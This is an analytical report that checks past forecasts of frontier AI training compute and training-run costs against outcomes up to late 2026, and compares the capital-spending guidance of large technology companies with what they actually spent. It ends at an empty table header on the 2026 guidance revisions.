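Grok 4 was on trend in July 2025, but the record for the largest training run has since fallen behind. If it had grown four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached between 3.2 × 10²⁷ and 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early November 2026. The largest run with a published estimate, GPT-6 Astra's, used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the best-performing models were already well below the trend before the record fell behind, and GPT-5 is the clearest example.

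### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The median estimate of its training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over twice GPT-4's and about a quarter of GPT-4.5's.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right. Epoch AI's first estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was based on test scores and would make the two models nearly equal. The hardware evidence suggests a higher figure. Epoch thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, which at 40% utilization comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates based on test scores are too low for models that perform poorly for their size, and GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing.

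Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

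Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

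This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch argues that OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and makes every experiment more expensive, and good training problems take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have tied up around half of them for three months. These are outsiders' inferences about OpenAI's motives, though they fit the timing well.

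Forecasters who applied the trend to GPT-5 greatly overestimated its training compute. In June 2025, traders on a small play-money prediction market, Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, gave only an 11% chance that it would be less than 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their median was about 7 × 10²⁶, about 13 times too high. One commenter extrapolated from Grok 3 with a five-month doubling time and got 10²⁷, 20 times too high. Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, was almost exactly on trend. The trend describes the largest run by any developer, so it is little help in predicting what a particular company will do next.

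### The best models and the largest runs

Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, which gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The largest runs could still have grown that fast, because the models with the most compute weren't clearly the best. Andrew Lohn, co-author of the 2022 Georgetown report, told Transformer that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," and that xAI had tried to get its results by brute force.

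The gap persisted in 2026. In early December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. That limit is a fifth of Grok 4's compute and about 3% of the trend value at the time. It is the firmest compute figure available for 2026 because it comes from the developer, but it is only an upper bound, and the disclosure doesn't identify the models it covers.

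### Testing the trend on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The New York Times put its training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 million times GPT-1's 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (reprinted in Bhatia, 2026, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*). The figure is therefore between 9 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

The reported hardware is consistent with this figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a post that OpenAI had trained the model on slightly more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The Japanese blogger 今泉 (2026) quotes the post in *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング*. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 30–50% utilization, 100,000 of them would need 93 to 154 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, an ordinary length for a large run. Huang didn't say how long the run took, so this calculation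 shows only that the figure is plausible.

The table extends the trend to GPT-6 Astra from four earlier record-holders, taking the outcome as 10²⁷ FLOP. Error factors are in brackets.

| Starting point | Years to GPT-6 Astra | Forecast at 4x a year | Forecast at 5x a year | Growth rate that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ (1.8) | 7.5 × 10²⁷ (7.5) | 3.6x |
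| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ (2.6) | 5.7 × 10²⁷ (5.7) | 3.0x |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 2.8 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ (2.3) | 4.2 × 10²⁷ (4.2) | 3.0x |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ (2.5) | 3.2 × 10²⁷ (3.2) | 1.8x |

Epoch's May 2024 baseline, which starts from Gemini Ultra, was nearly exact for Grok 4's training compute but 2.3 to 4.2 times too high for GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the share of growth missed is −27% to −48%, where the minus sign means the forecast was too high. The forecast was too high even though testing a trend on the day a new record is set favors the trend.

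These figures still don't establish a clean break from the trend. The published figure for GPT-6 Astra comes without a range, and if the true value were three times higher, the model would be on the fourfold trend. A larger run may also exist. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In a later reply to backslashN, Nesov cut several estimates by a factor of about four and put Claude Fable 5.0, a model in the same class, at 3 × 10²⁶. Such outside estimates can't settle whether growth has slowed, because one sentence from a developer can change even a careful one by that much.

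In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly five times as much. Epoch also expected compute growth to return to its earlier rate, but it hasn't so far. You's estimate that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 has narrowly held up among known models.

The next runs could close part of the gap. Huang wrote that another 400,000 chips were coming online. A run on those chips that lasted as long as GPT-6 Astra's would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach in January 2027. But Anthropic has delayed its next large pre-training run to that month, and Nesov expects it to use only about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

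### How many models passed 10²⁶ FLOP

In May 2025 Epoch AI also projected the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP: 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its method had three steps:

1. Project the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, which together gave growth of 4.6-fold a year.
2. Spread other models below the largest run in the same pattern as in 2010–2024.
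3. Multiply by the expected number of notable models, which had been growing 18% a year.

By the start of 2026, three models had estimates above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), so the projection was 3.3 times that count. Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth if Epoch's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were right. The true count may be higher, because several Google and OpenAI models have no estimate.

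The forecast for the start of 2027, now a few weeks away, also looks too high. GPT-6 Astra adds one model, and Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Claude Opus 5.5 are above the threshold. That brings the total to about seven, compared with 10 in Epoch's conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Undisclosed models could raise the total above 10, but reaching 30 would take a great many of them.

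Epoch's forecast of the largest run in 2026 was about right. The error came from the second step, because developers trained far fewer models close to that size than the historical pattern implied. In its sensitivity analysis, Epoch had found that the number of models near the largest run was the input that mattered most in the early years. Epoch had also warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would soon cover too many models to regulate easily, but in 2026 that threshold would have missed most new Claude models.

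It is too early to judge a forecast for a lower threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organization GovAI, predicts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33, so the count would have to grow 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year to reach that range.

### Chip sales grow half as fast

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than the largest training runs grew. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

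If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's compute doubles each year relative to that supply. Once runs stop getting longer, the largest run has to use double the share of the world's chips each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would pass half in about two years and reach the whole supply in about three. A company can delay this limit by giving more of its own compute to a single run, but the largest run can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely if chip supply grows only 2.5-fold.

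This limit probably doesn't explain the shortfall in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so computing capacity may be growing roughly sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could complete a run of 3.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two to three months. Colossus 2 may have reached that size too recently for anyone to have released a model from such a run, or its owner may have had better uses for the chips.

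### What counts as training compute

The shortfall in 2026 is a factor of two to four, and the choice of what to count can make as much difference.

Reinforcement learning is one reason. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so a developer that generates ten attempts at a problem and trains on one uses 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on learning. A count that leaves out generation would miss about three-quarters of the total. Whether to count generation was already a question for AlphaGo Zero's simulated games, but it mattered little for language models while post-training was 1% of the budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

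Synthetic data complicates the count, because a smaller model trained on text written by a larger one benefits from computation that doesn't appear in its own total. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have benefited from Mythos 5 in this way. If the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller one 10²⁶, the smaller model's total is either 10²⁶ or 4 × 10²⁶, depending on whether the larger model's compute is included. But including it for every model trained on the larger model's text would count the same operations several times. Developers also train existing models further and release the results under new names, so Epoch's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, as one model.

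FLOP counts also depend on the number format used. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and part of Nesov's fourfold revision came from assuming that Anthropic had used the 16-bit format. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could raise its FLOP count by more than a year's growth at the fourfold annual rate, without using more chips or time.

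## Forecasts of what a frontier training run would cost

A forecast in dollars avoids the problem of number formats, but it still depends on what the forecaster counts. The most detailed projection, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), put the cost of the largest run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027, two years later than Cotra had predicted. The costs of known runs have stayed fairly close to that projection. Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, gave figures about ten times the cost of any known run of 2025 or 2026. His figures are much closer to the cost of a whole cluster than to the cost of a run.

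### Three ways to price a model

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 45 that ranked in the top ten by training compute when released. They estimated the cost of the final training runs with the amortized method and the cloud-rental method. For four models they also used a development method, which adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts, and researchers' and engineers' pay to the amortized cost.

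The amortized method assumes that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its purchase price after one year:

value at start of run = purchase price ÷ e^(0.32 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost = value at start × 0.32 × length of run in years + electricity

The first two methods give very different estimates for GPT-4. OpenAI has not published when the training run started or how long it lasted, so the calculation below assumes that it began two years after Nvidia released the A100 chip and lasted 100 days.

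1. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network by 1.23, for about $30,600 per chip. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of all the hardware at $800 million, which would buy about 26,000 chips.
2. After two years the hardware is worth about $420 million.
3. It then loses value at about $135 million a year, or $37 million in 100 days. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million, which matches the published estimate.
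4. The run takes about 63 million chip-hours. At the cloud-rental estimate of $80 million, each costs $1.28, compared with 64 cents by the amortized method.

A cloud company's price also has to cover buildings, idle chips and profit, and under the amortized method, nearly half the hardware's value had been written off before the run began. Across all the models, cloud costs were about twice the amortized costs.

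The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra because Google doesn't sell its chips, so their cost is a guess. Manufacturing one of the chips Google used might cost $2,200, while an Nvidia chip of equal performance would sell for about $12,100. Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. They considered their estimates accurate only to within a factor of three to four for models trained on Nvidia-type chips and a factor of five for models trained on Google's.

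By the time of Grok 4, both methods gave a training cost of $490 million. After subtracting electricity, Epoch AI's amortized estimate works out to $1.74 to $1.89 per H100-hour for owning the chips, just under the rental price. The choice of method therefore makes no difference to the 2025 outcome but a large difference to the starting point.

The development method uses the weakest input, Cottier and colleagues' assumption that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu later found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending, which implies a multiple of about ten, although that spending covered everything OpenAI was working on, not just one model.

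### How the projection did

Amortized costs grew 2.4-fold a year (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) and cloud costs 2.6-fold. A revised version of the paper, with 41 models, has the same central figure for amortized costs and a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The data end in December 2023, so Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a fair test of the trends. The table extends them to that date.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Forecast | Error factor | Share of growth missed |
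|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, $40 million amortized | 2.4x | $305 million | 0.62 | 19% |
| GPT-4, $40 million amortized | 2.9x (models trained on Google's chips excluded) | $473 million | 0.97 | 1% |
| GPT-4, $80 million rented | 2.6x | $734 million | 1.5 | −22% |
| Gemini Ultra, $190 million rented | 2.6x | $868 million | 1.8 | −60% |

The first row is the projection that Cottier and colleagues actually made, and it was about 40% too low. Growth at the two ends of their 95% interval would have given $200 million and $550 million, so Grok 4 is inside the range. (They used 2023 dollars. Converting Grok 4's cost would take about 5% off it, which is too little to matter.)

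The same paper's trend was too high for rental cost, whereas the superforecasters' $35 million forecast was far too low for rental cost but nearly exact for amortized cost. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the amortized cost of the largest run grew 2.9-fold a year and the rental cost only 2.2-fold, because the gap between the two methods' estimates closed.

The rate in the second row gives a figure close to exact, and there's a case for preferring it. GPT-4 and Grok 4 were both trained on Nvidia chips, and excluding Google's chips removes the costs that Cottier and colleagues had to guess. But they reported that rate as a check and based their forecast on the lower one.

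The forecast was for the start of 2027, which is less than a month away. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives $1.1 billion for that date and about $840 million for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, training GPT-6 Astra would have cost nearly $980 million. That is probably too high, because its chips were newer. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year, and at that rate the run would have cost about $620 million. The trend was therefore between 14% too low and 36% too high, which is a good result for a forecast made more than two years earlier.

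The trend would have looked less accurate two months earlier. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database month by month. In July 2026, the record was still only about ten times GPT-4's cost, while the trend implied 18 times.

### Why the growth rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5

Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Most of the difference from the earlier rate of 2.4-fold seems to come from the choice of starting year, though it looks like a sharp acceleration and Epoch doesn't explain it on the dashboard. The 2.4-fold rate covers the years since 2016, whereas the dashboard's rate for training compute covers the years since 2020, and its rate for costs probably does too.

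The years in between were slow ones. The first version of Cottier and colleagues' paper prices AlphaGo Zero's run of 2017 at $600,000. The GPT-3 run of 2020 cost $2.1 million, a figure from Epoch's database that appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The growth between record-setting runs was as follows:

| Period | Cost at start and end | Growth per year |
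|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | $600,000 to $2.1 million | 1.6x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | $2.1 million to $40 million | 2.9x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | $40 million to $490 million | 2.9x |

The record cost grew at the same rate before and after GPT-4, with no acceleration after 2020. A trend line that starts in 2016 is flatter because it includes the lull after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) had already reported a faster rate, equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4 gives $446 million for Grok 4, an error factor of 0.91.

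None of this brings the growth rate up to 3.5-fold a year. The remaining difference probably arises because the trend line starts well below GPT-3, which is also why Epoch's fivefold rate for compute is higher than the growth of the record itself. The two dashboard rates are consistent with each other, because fivefold growth in compute divided by 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar is 3.4. But 3.5-fold growth from GPT-4 would have put Grok 4 at about $730 million, 1.5 times too high, so 2.9 looks like the better rate for the single most expensive run.

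*Trends in AI Supercomputers* tries to explain why the cost of training runs grew 2.4-fold a year while the cost of clusters grew only 1.9-fold. Its explanation is partly right, since runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and each one therefore uses up a larger share of its cluster's value. It also cites the rising cost of research staff, but that can't explain the gap because the 2.4-fold rate covers only hardware and electricity.

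### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute

A company's yearly compute bill is many times the cost of its largest training run. Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's spending on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024. According to the documents, OpenAI would spend $3 billion that year on training, $1.8 billion on running models for customers, and $1 billion on research, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research, which brings research and development to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. Counting only the $1 billion brings research and development to $4 billion. The documents rely on projections for the last quarter and leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

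The same breakdown gives a rough cost for GPT-4.5's final run. Epoch's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour. Multiplying their geometric midpoints gives about 185 million H100-hours and $390 million, or 8% of the research and development total. Using all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, though the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. The midpoint is nearly twice the $205 million that the model's estimated FLOP would cost at Grok 4's cost per FLOP.

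Since then the totals have grown much faster than the cost of any known run.

| Company and period | Compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | about $3 billion |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | about $6 billion |
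| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 and 2026 and the Anthropic figures for the first half of 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's 2023 and third-quarter figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. For 2025, Epoch AI adds $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training to $2.7 billion for serving customers, which Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin. The total of $6.8 billion is 42% of OpenAI's bill, which is consistent with separate reports that put the ratio at just over 40%.

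A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to the cost of its individual training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost about $98 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Anthropic spent about a hundred times that on compute in the third quarter alone. Much of that money went to serving customers, and some went to larger models such as Mythos.

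### Altman on GPT-4

Wired reported that at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether training the model had cost $100 million. He replied, "It's more than that."

If this claim refers to the final run, it doesn't fit the estimates of $40 million amortized and $80 million rented, though with a margin of error of three to four times it could still be true. It fits well if it refers to the total cost of development. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for all the work on GPT-4, including experiments, cost $90 million, and that hardware made up 47–65% of the development cost of the four models they studied. That implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. If the claim refers to the purchase price of the cluster, it is true but a huge understatement, since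 the hardware cost $800 million.

Altman was asked about training, which suggests that his answer covered only the final run. But as chief executive he may well have been thinking of the whole project, and no outsider knew what OpenAI paid Microsoft to rent computing. Because the model was already finished, his answer can be used to check estimates of its cost, but not forecasts.

### Amodei on billion-dollar models

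In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times on April 12, 2024, Amodei said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that the cost would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Cottier and colleagues cite the interview for the claim that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year and "up to ten billion-dollar training runs in the next two years". That phrase could also mean ten runs of a billion dollars each, but an article by the journalist Billy Perrigo, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* quotes, makes clear that $10 billion is the cost of one model. It reports that Amodei predicted models costing about $1 billion in 2024, and adds that the trend suggested about $10 billion for the next generation.

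The next table compares these figures with three outcomes, taking the forecast as $5 billion for 2025 and $10 billion for 2026. Error factors are in brackets. The final runs are those of GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the yearly bills are OpenAI's.

| Forecast | Final run | One company's compute for the year | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2024 | $390 million (2.6) | $6.8 billion (0.15) | $2–5 billion (0.2–0.5) |
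| $5 billion, 2025 | $490 million (10) | $16 billion (0.31) | $35 billion (0.14) |
| $10 billion, 2026 | $620–980 million (10–16) | $50 billion, planned (0.2) | $50–75 billion (0.13–0.2) |

The cluster costs are rough. The $35 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle data center, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The table applies that price to GPT-4.5's chips and to Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with an allowance for cheaper chips at Colossus 2.

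In April 2024, Amodei was discussing the cost of training a model, and Cottier and colleagues also interpreted his figures as the amortized cost of a run. On that reading, his figures were too high by a factor of 2.6 for models already in training, and by a factor of ten or more for the following two years. Including the cost of experiments could help explain the first gap. If total development compute cost 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, GPT-4.5's would have cost about $470 million to $1.6 billion. The same range of multiples would raise Grok 4's cost to $2 billion at most, still well short of $5 billion.

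A company may have completed a billion-dollar run in 2024 and never released the model, but the known evidence suggests otherwise. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost a year later, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

The $100 billion figure is harder to interpret because Amodei described it in two different ways. On Nicolai Tangen's podcast in June 2024, he said that models costing $10 billion or $100 billion would come in 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027. His range spanned a factor of ten and was conditional, since he was describing what might follow if spending went that high. He was more specific on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, where he expected a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and said that companies had ambitions to build $100 billion "clusters"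 by 2027.

A final training run in 2027 is very unlikely to cost $100 billion. Cottier and colleagues' trend reaches about $2.7 billion at the end of that year, and 3.5-fold annual growth from a $980 million GPT-6 Astra reaches only $5 billion. A company's total yearly spending on compute is much closer to $100 billion. OpenAI would pass that amount in 2027 if it doubled its planned 2026 spending, and its spending has been growing faster than that.

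The November wording supports reading the forecast as one about a cluster. On that reading, the forecast can't be scored yet but looks reasonable. Meta's Hyperion data center is due to reach a capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At New Carlisle's price per H100-equivalent, that capacity would cost $185 billion. It would cost about $83 billion if chips keep improving at the current rate and the rest of the building gets cheaper at the same rate.

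## What the largest technology companies said they would spend, and what they spent

Only a handful of companies can pay for clusters on the scale Amodei described, and the largest of them publish their spending plans. This makes capital expenditure (capex) one of the easiest AI inputs to check. Estimates of what a training run cost can be off by a factor of three or four, but Meta reports its capex to the nearest $10 million. Meta's first capex forecast for each year from 2022 to 2025 was off by 2% to 30%, far less than most forecasts of training compute. But Meta had big advantages over outside forecasters, because it decides what it spends and capex grows more slowly than the quantities they were forecasting.

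### How companies give guidance

Large US technology companies usually update their guidance for the year's capex when they report quarterly results. Meta gives a range in its finance chief's written outlook. It revises the range during the year, makes the last revision in late October, and reports actual spending about three months later. The error factors below use the midpoint of each range.

A company can publish its first spending forecast for a year before it has decided what to spend. In its October 2021 earnings release, *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021* (2021), Facebook (now Meta) said it expected capex of $29 billion to $34 billion for 2022. It called the range preliminary because it hadn't finished its 2022 budget.

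Meta also gave its first figures for 2023 and 2024 in the preceding October. Meta (2023) then announced that it would hold future first figures until its fourth-quarter results, which come out in late January or early February. The first figure for 2025 therefore came three months later in the cycle, which left less time for spending to diverge from it. Meta warns in its releases that results may differ materially from its expectations and that it has no obligation to update them.

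### Why the companies' figures aren't alike

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, while the other three companies use the calendar year. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims $600B in annual capital spending* (2025) lists Microsoft's plan of about $80 billion for "2025" alongside the others' plans, then gives an outside estimate of up to $121 billion for fiscal 2026. When spending grows that fast, shifting the year by six months changes the total a lot.

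Companies also differ in how they count leases. A finance lease works much like buying equipment on credit, and Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on such leases. That added only $2.5 billion to Meta's $69.7 billion of purchases in 2025, but leases may matter far more for Microsoft. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion in total. Subtracting Amazon's $200 billion and the midpoint of Alphabet's range leaves $115 billion for Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX*, a blog post by Fitzgerald (2026), estimates at least $140 billion for Microsoft that year. The two sources could differ because they treat leases differently or because they define the year differently.

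The share of capex that could go to AI also varies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. The rest included spending on warehouses. Fitzgerald puts AWS's ten-year average share at 44%. Facebook's forecast range for 2022 capex covered offices as well as data centers. In January 2025, Meta (2025) still expected most of that year's capex to go to its core business, though that business also relies on AI.

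Some AI spending never appears in capex. When Meta rents computing from a cloud provider, the rent is an operating expense. Meta also owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will invest about $8 billion and its partners will provide the other $33 billion. Meta will also pay rent once the leases begin in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether even Meta's $8 billion would count as capex. A company can therefore get more computing capacity without reporting more capex, so an accurate forecast of one doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the other.

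Even for a single company, the amount of computing power that a dollar of capex buys varies. It is lower in a year of heavy construction than in a year spent filling finished buildings with equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

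### Meta's plans from 2022 to 2025

Meta's releases give a complete series on one definition. The last two columns show the error factors for the first and last guidance.

| Year | First guidance | Last guidance (October) | Actual | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $29–34 billion (October 2021) | $32–33 billion | $32.0 billion | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 2023 | $34–39 billion (October 2022) | $27–29 billion | $28.1 billion | 1.30 | 1.00 |
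| 2024 | $30–35 billion (October 2023) | $38–40 billion | $39.2 billion | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 2025 | $60–65 billion (January 2025) | $70–72 billion | $72.2 billion | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Meta's near-perfect forecast for 2022 was hard to make because its spending grew so much that year. Meta had spent $19.2 billion in 2021, and the midpoint of its first range for 2022 implied growth of 64%. Spending actually grew 67%. In early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Meta attributed the range partly to a significant increase in AI and machine-learning investment.

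In October 2022, Meta (2022) expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, with AI capacity accounting for nearly all the growth. It then lowered the top of the range to $37 billion. The following February, Meta (2023) cut the range to $30 billion to $33 billion, after canceling several data-center projects and switching to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. It wrote off $1.3 billion on the canceled projects.

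By October 2023 Meta had lowered the range to $27–29 billion, and Meta (2024) reported actual spending of $28.1 billion. The first guidance had implied growth of 14%, but spending fell by 12%. Assuming that Meta would spend the same as in 2022 would have given an error factor of 1.14, smaller than the 1.30 for Meta's first guidance. Revisions up to February, when Meta changed its plans, removed a little over half of the error (measured in logarithms), and further reductions during the year removed the rest.

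Meta's first forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were instead too low. It initially expected to spend $30–35 billion in 2024. In February 2024, it widened the range to $30–37 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it needed. By October, Meta (2024) expected $38–40 billion, entirely above the February range. The 2025 forecast rose from $60–65 billion to $66–72 billion, and in October Meta (2025) narrowed it to $70–72 billion. In January, Meta (2026) reported that its 2025 spending was slightly above $72 billion.

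Meta's first forecast for 2025 was much better than its first for 2024, although their error factors are similar. Capex grew 40% in 2024, and the forecast missed 56% of that growth. In 2025 capex grew 84%, and the forecast missed 24% of the growth. The 2025 forecast comes from a later release, the fourth-quarter one, but this explains little of the improvement. Using the fourth-quarter release for 2024 as well improves that year's error factor only from 0.83 to 0.85. For 2023, the same change cuts the error from 30% to 12%, because most of the cancellations came in the three months before that release.

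### Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025

Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and at first planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, an increase of 43%, according to S&P Global (2025). By August it had raised the 2025 figure to $85 billion, citing demand for cloud and AI infrastructure. If it had spent $85 billion, the first plan would have missed 26% of the growth on a log scale, about the same share as Meta's.

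Even Alphabet's $85 billion forecast for 2025 was probably too low. The company spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates was 114% more than a year earlier. Those figures imply that it spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $96 billion.

A rough check is possible for the three companies together. Their 2026 plans of $495 billion were 61% above 2025, by S&P Global's count, so they spent about $307 billion in 2025. Early in that year, the available figures added up to $261 billion:

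- $75 billion at Alphabet
- $106 billion at Amazon (a projection that S&P Global reported in February)
- about $80 billion at Microsoft

That gives an error factor of 0.85, close to Meta's 0.87. By August, the combined forecast had risen to about $283 billion, with Alphabet at $85 billion and Amazon spending at a rate of more than $118 billion a year, and the error factor was 0.92. Microsoft's fiscal year makes the comparison less exact, but the combined forecast was too low unless Microsoft spent far less than planned.

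These error factors look small next to those for training compute partly because capex grows more slowly. The $495 billion planned for 2026 was six times what the three companies spent in 2020. Their capex grew about 3.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 1.3-fold a year, while the cost of the largest training run grew 2.9-fold a year over roughly the same period. A 15% error in one year's capex equals about half a year of growth at capex's average rate, but less than two months at the rate training costs grew.

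### The 2026 revisions

Fitzgerald's tables show how guidance for 2026 changed between January and October. The last column divides January's figure by October's, using midpoints.

| Company | January | July | October | January ÷ October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
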